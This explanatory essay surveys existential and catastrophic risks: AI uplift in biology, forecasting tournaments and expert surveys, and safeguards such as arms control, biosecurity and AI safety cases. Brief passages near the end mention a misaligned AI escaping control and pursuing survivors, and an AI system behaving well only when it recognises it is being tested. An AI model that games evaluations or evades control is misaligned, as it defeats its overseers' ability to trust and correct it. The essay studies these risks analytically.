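*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found a much larger effect on biology problems that people could solve at a computer. Beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison.

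The two results are compatible because someone can know what to do without being able to do it by hand. Both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain biological or other weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later. Neither company claimed to have shown that its system could give a beginner this much help.

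Specialised AI tools for biology are a separate concern, because skilled scientists may benefit from them more than beginners do. Researchers from RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, studied 57 of the most advanced tools and rated 13 as high priorities for reducing risk. Many of the riskiest were fully open source, so anyone could download them.

For now, this evidence is more relevant to pandemics in general than to extinction, because an attacker who made a dangerous virus with AI's help would still have no way to spread it to every isolated community.

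### Discovering things faster than their side effects

AI could also increase unseen and latent risks by speeding up invention. If it helps scientists develop many more new materials and organisms, people may start using them widely before anyone has had time to notice slow or indirect harm, as happened with CFCs.

Suppose a new substance's side effects take 20 years to become visible, and one substance in a hundred is seriously dangerous. If industry introduces one new substance a year, 20 will be in use by the time the first one's side effects are visible, and the expected number of dangerous ones is 0.2. If AI raises the rate to ten a year, 200 will be in use by then, and the expected number rises to two.

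AI could also speed up the search for side effects. Molina and Rowland found the danger of CFCs largely through theory and calculation, and AI might do such work much faster. But some evidence would still take years to collect, such as ozone readings like those from Halley Bay, or studies that follow children exposed to lead as they grow up.

So far, this is an argument about how people discover side effects, and we have no direct evidence that AI is widening the gap. It could do so with mirror bacteria, which scientists in 2024 thought would take at least a decade to make. If AI shortened that to three years, governments would have much less time to agree on a ban.

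## How likely is each kind of catastrophe?

Estimates of the chance that humanity will die out or suffer another irreversible disaster within about a century range from 1 to nearly 20 per cent. Their methods differ, and they often cover different disasters.

### Counting, modelling and judging

The simplest method is to count how often something happens. Astronomers have worked out the paths of about 95 per cent of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide. This lets them estimate the chance that one will hit the Earth in the next hundred years at about 1 in 120,000. ÓhÉigeartaigh takes this figure from the philosopher Toby Ord.

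Counting past events works less well for very large volcanic eruptions. Eruptions as large as Toba's, 74,000 years ago, may happen anywhere from once every 60,000 years to once every 6 million, so the chance of one in a given century could be between 1 in 600 and 1 in 60,000. Volcanologists doubt that a single eruption of this size could kill everyone.

If a disaster has never happened but would consist of familiar steps, researchers can estimate how likely each step is and multiply the probabilities. The models of inadvertent nuclear war and laboratory escapes work this way, but no records exist for the last step, from a war or pandemic to extinction. Similarly, climate models can calculate the warming but not whether societies would survive it.

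For misaligned AI, or a technology not yet invented, there are no past catastrophes to count and no agreed list of steps that would lead to one. Researchers therefore ask experts for estimates, which experts can always give, even with little evidence. In September 2026, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

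### Estimates that cover every danger

Few people have tried to estimate all the main dangers together. The best-known attempts cover different outcomes, so their totals are not directly comparable.

| Estimate | Who made it | Outcome | Period | Chance from all causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 | People at a conference on catastrophic risk | Extinction | By 2100 | 19% |
| *The Precipice*, 2020 | Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | About 17% (1 in 6) |
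| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | 80 experts | Extinction | By 2100 | 6% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | 89 superforecasters | Extinction | By 2100 | 1% |

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 survey was informal. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction from superintelligent AI and the same from weapons built with molecular nanotechnology, which would assemble materials atom by atom. The figure was 2 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 1 per cent for nuclear war. Twelve years later, Ord's table had no separate line for nanotechnology. Opinion about which technologies were coming had changed, though no experiment had shown nanotechnology to be safe.

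Ord's total includes permanent collapse and permanent oppression as well as extinction. Even specialists blur this distinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh, for example, describes Ord's one in ten for unaligned AI as a chance of extinction. Ord meant his numbers to be right only to an order of magnitude. He also assumed that people would make some effort to reduce the dangers, and thought the total might be one in three if they did not.

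The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies how to improve predictions, published the results of its tournament in 2023. The superforecasters had unusually good forecasting records. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), also from the institute, explains that most of them had ranked in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in one year of a forecasting contest run by a US intelligence agency. That contest covered near-term geopolitical events, so it did not test whether anyone can forecast a century ahead.

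Forecasters in the tournament estimated the chance of catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and of extinction, defined as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. The table gives the median estimate for each by 2100. For each individual danger, the experts' estimates come from specialists in that danger.

| Cause | Catastrophe, experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, experts | Extinction, superforecasters |
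|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered disease | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

The two groups' estimates are much closer for catastrophe than for extinction. For engineered disease, they differ by a factor of about 4 for catastrophe and 100 for extinction. The groups therefore disagree mostly about whether anyone would survive a catastrophe, which is also the question with the least evidence.

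Both groups' forecasts imply that an AI catastrophe is unusually likely to end in extinction. Dividing the median probability of extinction by that of catastrophe gives roughly one in four for the experts and one in six for the superforecasters. For nuclear war, the figures are about one in 15 and one in 54. This fits the argument that AI could pursue survivors, unlike the soot from a nuclear war, though the forecasters may simply have had that argument in mind.

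### Why the forecasters did not converge

The two groups in the tournament remained far apart even after months of discussion. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and explained their reasons to other teams. Waiting until 2100 to score the answers was impractical, so the organisers also rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say.

The institute tried again with AI in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 11 people worried about AI, mostly experts, and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. They spent about eight weeks reading and debating. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

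Misunderstanding could explain little of the disagreement, because each side could describe the other's arguments well. The two sides also differed little about the next few years. Learning the answer to the best question they could find that would be settled by 2030 would have closed only a small part of the gap. Most people on both sides also expected very capable AI by 2100.

The two groups disagreed more deeply about how the world usually changes. The sceptics expected it to change slowly and thought that a prediction of extinction needed very strong evidence. The worried group thought that creating something more capable than people was enough to make a disaster plausible. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon a disaster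 might come.

### What AI researchers say

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. All the survey data so far date from before 2025, including the results published in September 2026, which are from December 2024.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | An "extremely bad" long-run effect of human-level AI, such as extinction | 5% | Not given |
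| 2023 | 2,778, of whom 1,321 answered this question | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | The same as in 2023 | 10% | 18.3% |

The 2016 figure comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the 2023 figures from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and the 2024 figures from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The 2023 and 2024 question set no deadline, so its answers don't give a chance per century. It also combined extinction with loss of power, so the outcome is closer to existential catastrophe.

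The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high answers. In 2024, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

Portfolio reports that only about a tenth of the people invited in 2024 responded. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled. The choice of respondents can greatly affect the result. When organisers put a slightly altered version of the 2023 question to the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, the average answer was 50.5 per cent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns that people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about how far it can go.

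Wording can matter even more. In 2024, AI Impacts' respondents gave a median date of 2042 for even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the median date was 2098, although the two achievements sound very similar.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the way a question is asked affected the public's answers even more. When people were asked for a percentage, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent. Others saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median estimate was about 1 in 15 million. Most people evidently have no settled estimate of the risk.

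### The latest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of a survey in May and June 2026, which asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts gave one answer for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and another for rapid progress, in which it can match or beat the best people at mental and physical work.

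| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30 per cent.

Even the 10 per cent figure is slightly lower than the 12 per cent that AI specialists gave in the 2022 tournament without assuming rapid progress. The two figures come from different people, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become calmer. About two in five of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a common concern.

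In a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a large enough wave of fraud would qualify even if nobody died.

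### Sorting the estimates by knowledge and intention

Nearly all these figures are for a technology, such as nuclear weapons, rather than for a cause, such as a false alarm. Ord's list is the most detailed, but it can only partly be sorted into the six classes.

| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mostly accident risk |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Accident, malicious or conflict risk |
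| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 | Could be any class |
| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 | Several classes |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Accident or conflict risk |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Commons risk, partly latent |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Commons or latent risk |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | Natural risk |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars | 1 in 10,000 | Natural risk |

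We cannot divide the estimates for engineered pandemics and nuclear war, because Ord does not say how much of each comes from mistakes and how much from attacks. By "unforeseen" dangers, Ord means those that nobody can name today, so they may not all be unseen risks. For example, if a terrorist uses a weapon invented in 2060, that will be a malicious risk, even though nobody can foresee it now.

If all misalignment counts as accident risk, accidents make up at least 10 percentage points of Ord's total. Deliberate harm could account for between almost none and about 9 points, depending on how we divide the four mixed rows. The 10 points are also debatable, because Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention advanced AI as a possible source of unseen risk, and a gradual loss of control would belong with commons risks.

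A few estimates separate causes. Respondents to the 2008 survey thought extinction more likely from nanotechnology weapons (a median estimate of 5 per cent) than from a nanotechnology accident (0.5 per cent), and more likely from nuclear war (1 per cent) than from nuclear terrorism (0.03 per cent). The estimates for inadvertent nuclear war, biological terrorism and biological warfare each cover a single cause too.

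For AI, the evidence about causes mostly concerns smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an event that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage, and the median expert gave it a 62 per cent chance by 2050. Panel members most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, so they didn't clearly consider either accidents or attacks the more likely cause.

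In AI Impacts' latest survey, about 70 per cent of researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about AI helping dangerous groups obtain tools such as engineered viruses, and 46 per cent were as concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals. These figures measure concern rather than probability, and a researcher could reasonably worry more about the likelier harm than the larger one.

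### Which dangers are growing?

It can be easier to tell whether a danger is growing than to say how large it is. A 2022 US law required the government to assess global catastrophic risks, and RAND carried out the work. Its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) covers asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI.

The RAND researchers concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. They attributed the increase to pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI, which all depend on human activity. They found no such increase for asteroids or supervolcanoes, and better detection may make asteroids less dangerous.

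Their reasons included fast technological change and weak international cooperation, which affect several dangers at once. They did not give an overall probability. Their assessment is therefore harder to quote than Ord's one in six, but it is probably more reliable, because judging whether a danger is rising or falling takes less evidence than judging how large it is. However, a government cannot use the assessment to determine whether a rising danger is still negligible.

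### Are the estimates too high?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks many estimates of extinction risk are exaggerated. In a series of essays called *Exaggerating the Risks*, he argues that extinction is such an extreme outcome that anyone who thinks it likely should explain in detail how it would happen. He finds that the published arguments are often short, and that the estimates rely on the opinions of a small community whose members cite one another. He also complains that when critics examine climate change or disease closely, proponents tend to shift to AI, where claims are hardest to check.

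On climate change, his criticism has support within that community. John Halstead, who wrote a long report on the subject in 2022, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from its indirect effects at around 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of Ord's figure for climate change.

Estimates for engineered disease show a similar gap. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's highest figure for research, added to their figures for terrorism and war, gives a total of about 1 in 3,700 over a century. Ord's estimate is more than 100 times higher. He counts a somewhat broader range of outcomes, and their models leave out future biotechnology, which might justify part of the difference. But nobody has published a calculation that reconciles the two figures. Secrecy makes the disagreement hard to resolve, because a detailed description of how a disease could kill everyone would also help an attacker.

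In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad argues that high estimates of risk make prevention less valuable. If the risk is one in six every century, humanity's chance of surviving ten centuries is (5/6)^10, or about 16 per cent. Preventing this century's disaster would then add much less to humanity's expected future than people often suppose, because another would probably follow soon. Ord's answer is that the risk will fall if humanity gets through the present period, which may be right but is a further prediction. Thorstad's calculation concerns the value of prevention, so it gives no reason to think that the risk itself is low.

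### Or too low?

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

AI Impacts' respondents have also kept moving their forecasts earlier. The median forecast for when machines will be able to do every task better than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest one. An unbiased forecaster should make revisions in both directions, so repeated revisions in one direction suggest that the previous forecasts were too late.

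In November 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported that AI development at the company Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. But according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

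Faster progress does not by itself show that AI is more dangerous. In the institute's follow-up, people who had predicted the near future more accurately did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk. Some sceptics expect AI to become very capable but think people would still control it.

However, experts on the institute's 2026 panel did link the two, as they thought catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely if progress was rapid. Suppose progress can only be slow or rapid, and the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent if it is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. An expert who gave rapid progress a 20 per cent chance would put the overall chance of catastrophe at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6 per cent. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 60 per cent would raise the overall chance to 6.8 per cent. By their own reasoning, experts who have underestimated progress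 should therefore probably increase their estimates, though by less than a factor of ten.

### What can we conclude when estimates differ so much?

The result of averaging the estimates depends on which average we use. For extinction from engineered disease, the tournament's two medians were 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent. Their ordinary average is about 0.5 per cent, while their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 0.1 per cent. Neither average is more scientific than the other, and averaging adds no new evidence.

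The estimates agree more on the ranking of the dangers than on their probabilities. AI ranks first or joint first as a cause of extinction or existential catastrophe in all four estimates in the first table, and human-made dangers rank far above natural ones. The long survival of our species independently supports the gap between human-made and natural dangers. AI's top ranking has much less independent support, because the respondents had often read the same books, and Ord worked at the Oxford institute that ran the 2008 survey. The ranking also depends on the outcome, since superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity.

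Some decisions do not require a precise estimate. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38 per cent, among the lowest figures in these surveys, but in a population of 8 billion that would still mean about 30 million expected deaths. If that figure is even roughly right, research that might reduce the danger is worth funding, and an estimate of 3 per cent would only strengthen the case.

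Other decisions depend heavily on the probability of extinction. Suppose that delaying a medical technology by ten years would cause 50 million deaths but remove a danger of extinction. Among people alive today, the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented if that danger were 0.38 per cent, but would save about 240 million lives if it were 3 per cent. Both figures come from the same tournament, whose participants still disagreed after months of argument.

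## Which safeguards work against which danger?

We can compare safeguards without knowing exactly how likely extinction is, because a measure that halves the risk does so whether the risk is large or small. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide defences into three stages. Prevention stops a disaster from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops it from killing everyone.

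### Three chances to stop a disaster

Humanity dies out only if all three stages fail, so the probability of extinction is a product:

p = c × g × e

Here *c* is the chance that a catastrophe starts, *g* is the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. If, for some danger over the next century, *c* is 20 per cent, *g* is 10 per cent and *e* is 1 per cent, the chance of extinction is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 5,000. Halving any one of the three reduces the chance of extinction to 1 in 10,000.

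Cutting a factor by half a percentage point reduces the risk more when that factor is small. Lowering *c* from 20 to 19.5 per cent removes a fortieth of the risk, while lowering *e* from 1 to 0.5 per cent removes half. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend looking for the factor that we can halve most often with the money available. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, for example, the damage will almost certainly be global. Since *g* is close to 100 per cent and very hard to reduce, the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food. For most other dangers, the cheap improvements at any one stage soon run out, so a large budget should cover all three stages.

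The formula covers only extinction. In the example, the chance of a global catastrophe is *c* × *g*, or 2 per cent. Better prevention or response could halve that, but a refuge that saved a few thousand people would leave it at 2 per cent. Anyone who also wants to avoid billions of deaths has a reason to favour prevention and response, even where resilience is cheaper.

Response works best against disasters that grow in many small steps. If an outbreak doubles every three days, health workers who start 12 days earlier face a sixteenth as many cases. Nuclear war grows in very few steps. A handful of people can launch hundreds of missiles, which leaves little time to intervene after they decide to launch.

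Resilience is the least tested stage. Some researchers have proposed underground refuges with permanent crews. Nick Beckstead argues that these would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some of the same protection. Refuges would also be less useful against an enemy who could locate them.

### When the stages fail together

Multiplying the average failure rates of the three stages can badly understate the risk that all three fail if the same event weakens them all. Suppose each stage normally fails 10 per cent of the time, but a breakdown in relations between the great powers raises this to 80 per cent. The chance that all three fail is 0.1 per cent in normal times and about 51 per cent during a breakdown. If the world spends a tenth of its time in a breakdown, the overall chance is about 5.2 per cent. Each stage fails 17 per cent of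 the time on average, and multiplying those averages gives only 0.5 per cent.

In this example, halving the time spent in a breakdown would cut the overall chance to about 2.7 per cent, while making one stage twice as reliable in normal times would hardly change it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such causes risk factors, and argue that reducing them is worthwhile even when they could not kill everyone by themselves.

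An attack can disable a safeguard against accidents. In 1977, two planes collided on a runway in Tenerife in the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack had closed another airport, and the planes diverted to Tenerife blocked the taxiway that would have kept the two apart.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Prevention depends more than the later stages on what people knew and intended.

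| Class | Main remedy | Where it helped | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen risk | Study a new activity before starting it | Scientists warned about mirror bacteria before anyone could make them | The designers of Castle Bravo overlooked a reaction |
| Accident risk | Fail-safe design and incident reporting | Airlines learn from one another's near misses | Laboratories report infections unevenly |
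| Malicious risk | Control of materials, and policing | No terrorist group is known to have had a nuclear weapon | Aum Shinrikyo made sarin |
| Latent risk | Long-term monitoring | Readings at Halley Bay revealed the ozone hole | Low doses of lead harmed children for decades |
| Commons risk | Binding agreements | Governments phased out CFCs | Carbon dioxide is still building up |
| Conflict risk | Arms control and verification | The superpowers scrapped a whole category of missiles | The Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons |

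### Learning from accidents

A fail-safe device becomes harmless when it breaks. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe stops the train. American engineers applied the same idea to nuclear weapons by adding parts that fail early in a fire and leave the bomb unable to explode.

A whole nuclear force is harder to make fail-safe. A force that shuts down whenever it loses communications cannot start a war by accident, but an enemy could disarm it by cutting its communications. Governments that rely on deterrence want weapons that always fire on command and never by mistake, and a design that helps with one can weaken the other.

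Incident reporting lets organisations correct a fault before it kills anyone. In 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines. In 1976, the United States set up a confidential reporting system run by NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. Flying has since become much safer, though better equipment and training also contributed.

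Nuclear forces and laboratories have no reporting system as open as aviation's. NORAD stopped publishing its false-alarm figures in the 1980s, and many laboratory infections probably go unreported. Staff may fear losing their jobs if they admit a mistake, but a promise never to punish anyone would also protect reckless people. The aviation system therefore normally waives penalties only for unintentional violations.

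Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also suggest insurance, which would make companies pay for the danger they create. This works only for damage that the company and its insurer can afford. A firm worth 100 billion dollars that causes 10 trillion dollars of damage can pay for at most 1 per cent of it, and after an extinction there would be nobody to compensate.

### Limits on nuclear weapons

Inspections can help countries check whether a rival is complying with an arms treaty. The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), the treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each to make up to 18 inspections a year. The pandemic halted inspections in 2020, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further, so both countries had to rely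 mostly on their own intelligence.

Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026 put both the United States and Russia above New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. This does not prove that either country cheated, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.

After the treaty expired in February 2026, Russia offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, and says it received no answer, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. The United States wants any new agreement to include China, while Russia wants it to take British and French weapons into account. France announced in March that it would stop publishing the size of its arsenal.

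Each extra country makes a nuclear arms agreement harder to reach, because the number of relationships to settle rises from one between two countries to ten among five. The arsenals are also very unequal. A common limit of 1,550 deployed warheads would let China, which has about 34, deploy many more, while equal percentage cuts would make its disadvantage permanent.

On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that nobody could win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one. They promised to discuss how to reduce nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged that the declaration was not binding.

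A similar statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985 had more effect. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* says it helped prepare the way for a 1987 treaty that eliminated the two countries' medium-range land-based missiles, and for large cuts in long-range weapons under START I in 1991. The world now has about 12,000 warheads, down more than 80 per cent from about 70,000 at the Cold War peak.

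Treaties only partly explain why arsenals shrank, since the Cold War was ending and both sides had less reason to keep so many weapons. The 1987 treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it. Arms control seems to work best when relations are already improving, so it offers the least protection when the danger is greatest. Agreements reached in calmer periods are still useful, because inspections can continue for some time after relations turn bad.

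Limits on warheads mainly reduce the damage a war would do. To make an accidental war less likely, countries also need more time to decide, reliable warning systems and a way to reach each other quickly.

### Biological weapons and dangerous research

The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. Members spent years negotiating an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

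Biological weapons are hard to check for. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a small sample of bacteria can grow into a large stock, and the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. Chemical weapons are easier to check. The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectors, and its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023, although Syria had used chemical weapons after joining. Inspections of biological facilities could still make a large weapons programme harder to hide, even if they missed a small one.

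Rules on research deal with accidents more than weapons. In 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It ended the pause in 2017 and introduced a special review for such projects. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to stop funding dangerous research of this kind until they had replaced the existing policy. Rules attached to government money do not cover a private laboratory that pays for its own work, or one in another country.

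To prevent misuse, Bostrom suggests background checks on some laboratory staff, better tracking of materials and protection for whistleblowers. He also proposes that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that fewer people need their own machines. Anyone who ordered part of a dangerous virus would then have to get past the company's checks. These measures would help most against attackers who lack skill or equipment, and less against a trusted scientist with legitimate access.

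### Looking for dangers nobody has noticed

Treaties and locks cannot prevent a harm that nobody suspects. Monitoring can detect it once it has begun, if the instruments measure the right thing. Horizon scanning, the regular search for possible new dangers, is meant to find it earlier. Whether it works is hard to test, because a long enough list of possible dangers will eventually include a real one. A fair test would also count false alarms and missed dangers.

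In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that researchers map how possible technologies depend on one another, as in a strategy game's "tech tree", and mark the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. He argues that the map need not cover every detail, just as a car mechanic needs to know only how the main groups of parts work together and which tend to fail.

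A map like this might have helped with mirror bacteria, because biologists could list the steps needed to make them. It would probably not have helped with CFCs. Engineers knew how to make them and what they were for, but the danger lay in the chemistry of the stratosphere. A detailed map could also show attackers what to work on. Bostrom describes the same difficulty for a scientist who discovers an easy way to make a nuclear bomb. The scientist can't persuade colleagues to stay silent without explaining why, which spreads the secret.

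Warnings also have to reach people who can act on them. A company's safety team may find a danger that its managers never hear about. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore treat the path a warning takes from researcher to decision-maker as part of the safeguard.

### Could the world police everyone?

Bostrom argues that none of these partial measures would be enough if almost anyone could cause mass destruction. Threats of punishment would not deter someone willing to die, and nobody can restrict materials as common as glass and batteries. The only general protections he finds are policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate.

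To show what such policing might involve, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software examines the recordings and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send police. He calculates that if the system cost about 140 dollars per person a year, it would take less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output.

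Even very accurate software for detecting people who are planning mass murder would flag many innocent people. Suppose one person in a million is planning mass murder, or 8,000 people worldwide, and the software detects 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, roughly 1,000 for every plotter. It would also miss 80 plotters, which is too many if any one of them could devastate civilisation.

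Bostrom looks to global governance to stop states from attacking each other. Policing would not stop them, and could even make their wars worse by strengthening their control over their own people. Some dangers would require both policing and global governance, since an attacker could prepare a pandemic in a single country that refused to monitor its citizens.

He does not conclude that the world should build this system. He says it could help dictators crush opposition, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. But he worries that a surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. Governments could build the system early and leave it mostly switched off, though whoever later seized power would find it ready to use. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use would reduce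 that danger, but a determined government might remove those bodies.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had seen no data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more harm with guns, bombs, germs or computers. The post quotes Anders Sandberg, who had also found no strong trend. By one index of weapon lethality, an AK-47 rifle was about as lethal per dollar as a nuclear bomb.

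Hanson also warned that "bad cases make bad law", because it is hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that calls for more government against an equally unlikely one that calls for less. He thought that Bostrom had passed too quickly over the disadvantages of strong government and that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly.

Hanson is right to ask for data, but if the first clear evidence of a trend were an engineered pandemic, waiting for it would mean acting only after many people had died.

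Surveillance might also create some of the people it is meant to stop. Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule drives some of its victims to want everyone dead, as happens to Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye is fictional, and nobody knows how common such people are. But if surveillance stopped nine attackers in ten and oppression produced ten times as many, the same number would get through. Permanent worldwide oppression would also be an existential catastrophe in itself, so a safeguard that risked it would have to prevent a larger risk than it created. Controls on particular laboratories and materials carry much less of this danger, which is a good reason to try them first, as Bostrom suggests.

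### Safeguards for AI

Most of these safeguards have some use against AI, because AI is dangerous in several ways. Limits on dangerous answers and checks on customers can reduce misuse, while testing and incident reports can help with accidents. None of these measures stops companies from racing each other, which would take rules that bind all of them.

Resilience is the weakest of the three stages of defence against a misaligned AI system that could pursue survivors. The abilities it would use to pursue them might also help it get past all three stages, so work to prevent it from escaping control is probably worth more than shelters.

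Regulators could ask developers for a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This puts the burden of proof on the developer rather than the regulator. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

A safety case can become a paperwork exercise that misses real dangers. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A later review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people responsible assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. In a safety case for AI, test results may also be misleading, because a system might behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. An independent reviewer with access to the system could catch some errors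 but might still accept a flawed argument.

A company can also pause its own work when it finds a danger. The pause gives it time to fix the system, but competitors may catch up in the meantime. Voluntary commitments have a similar weakness, because a company can drop them when they become expensive.

The European Union's AI Act also allows the European Commission to demand information about general-purpose AI models, evaluate them and order their withdrawal from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers. They give companies a reason to comply that a promise does not, but they may not cover a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratories outside the EU.

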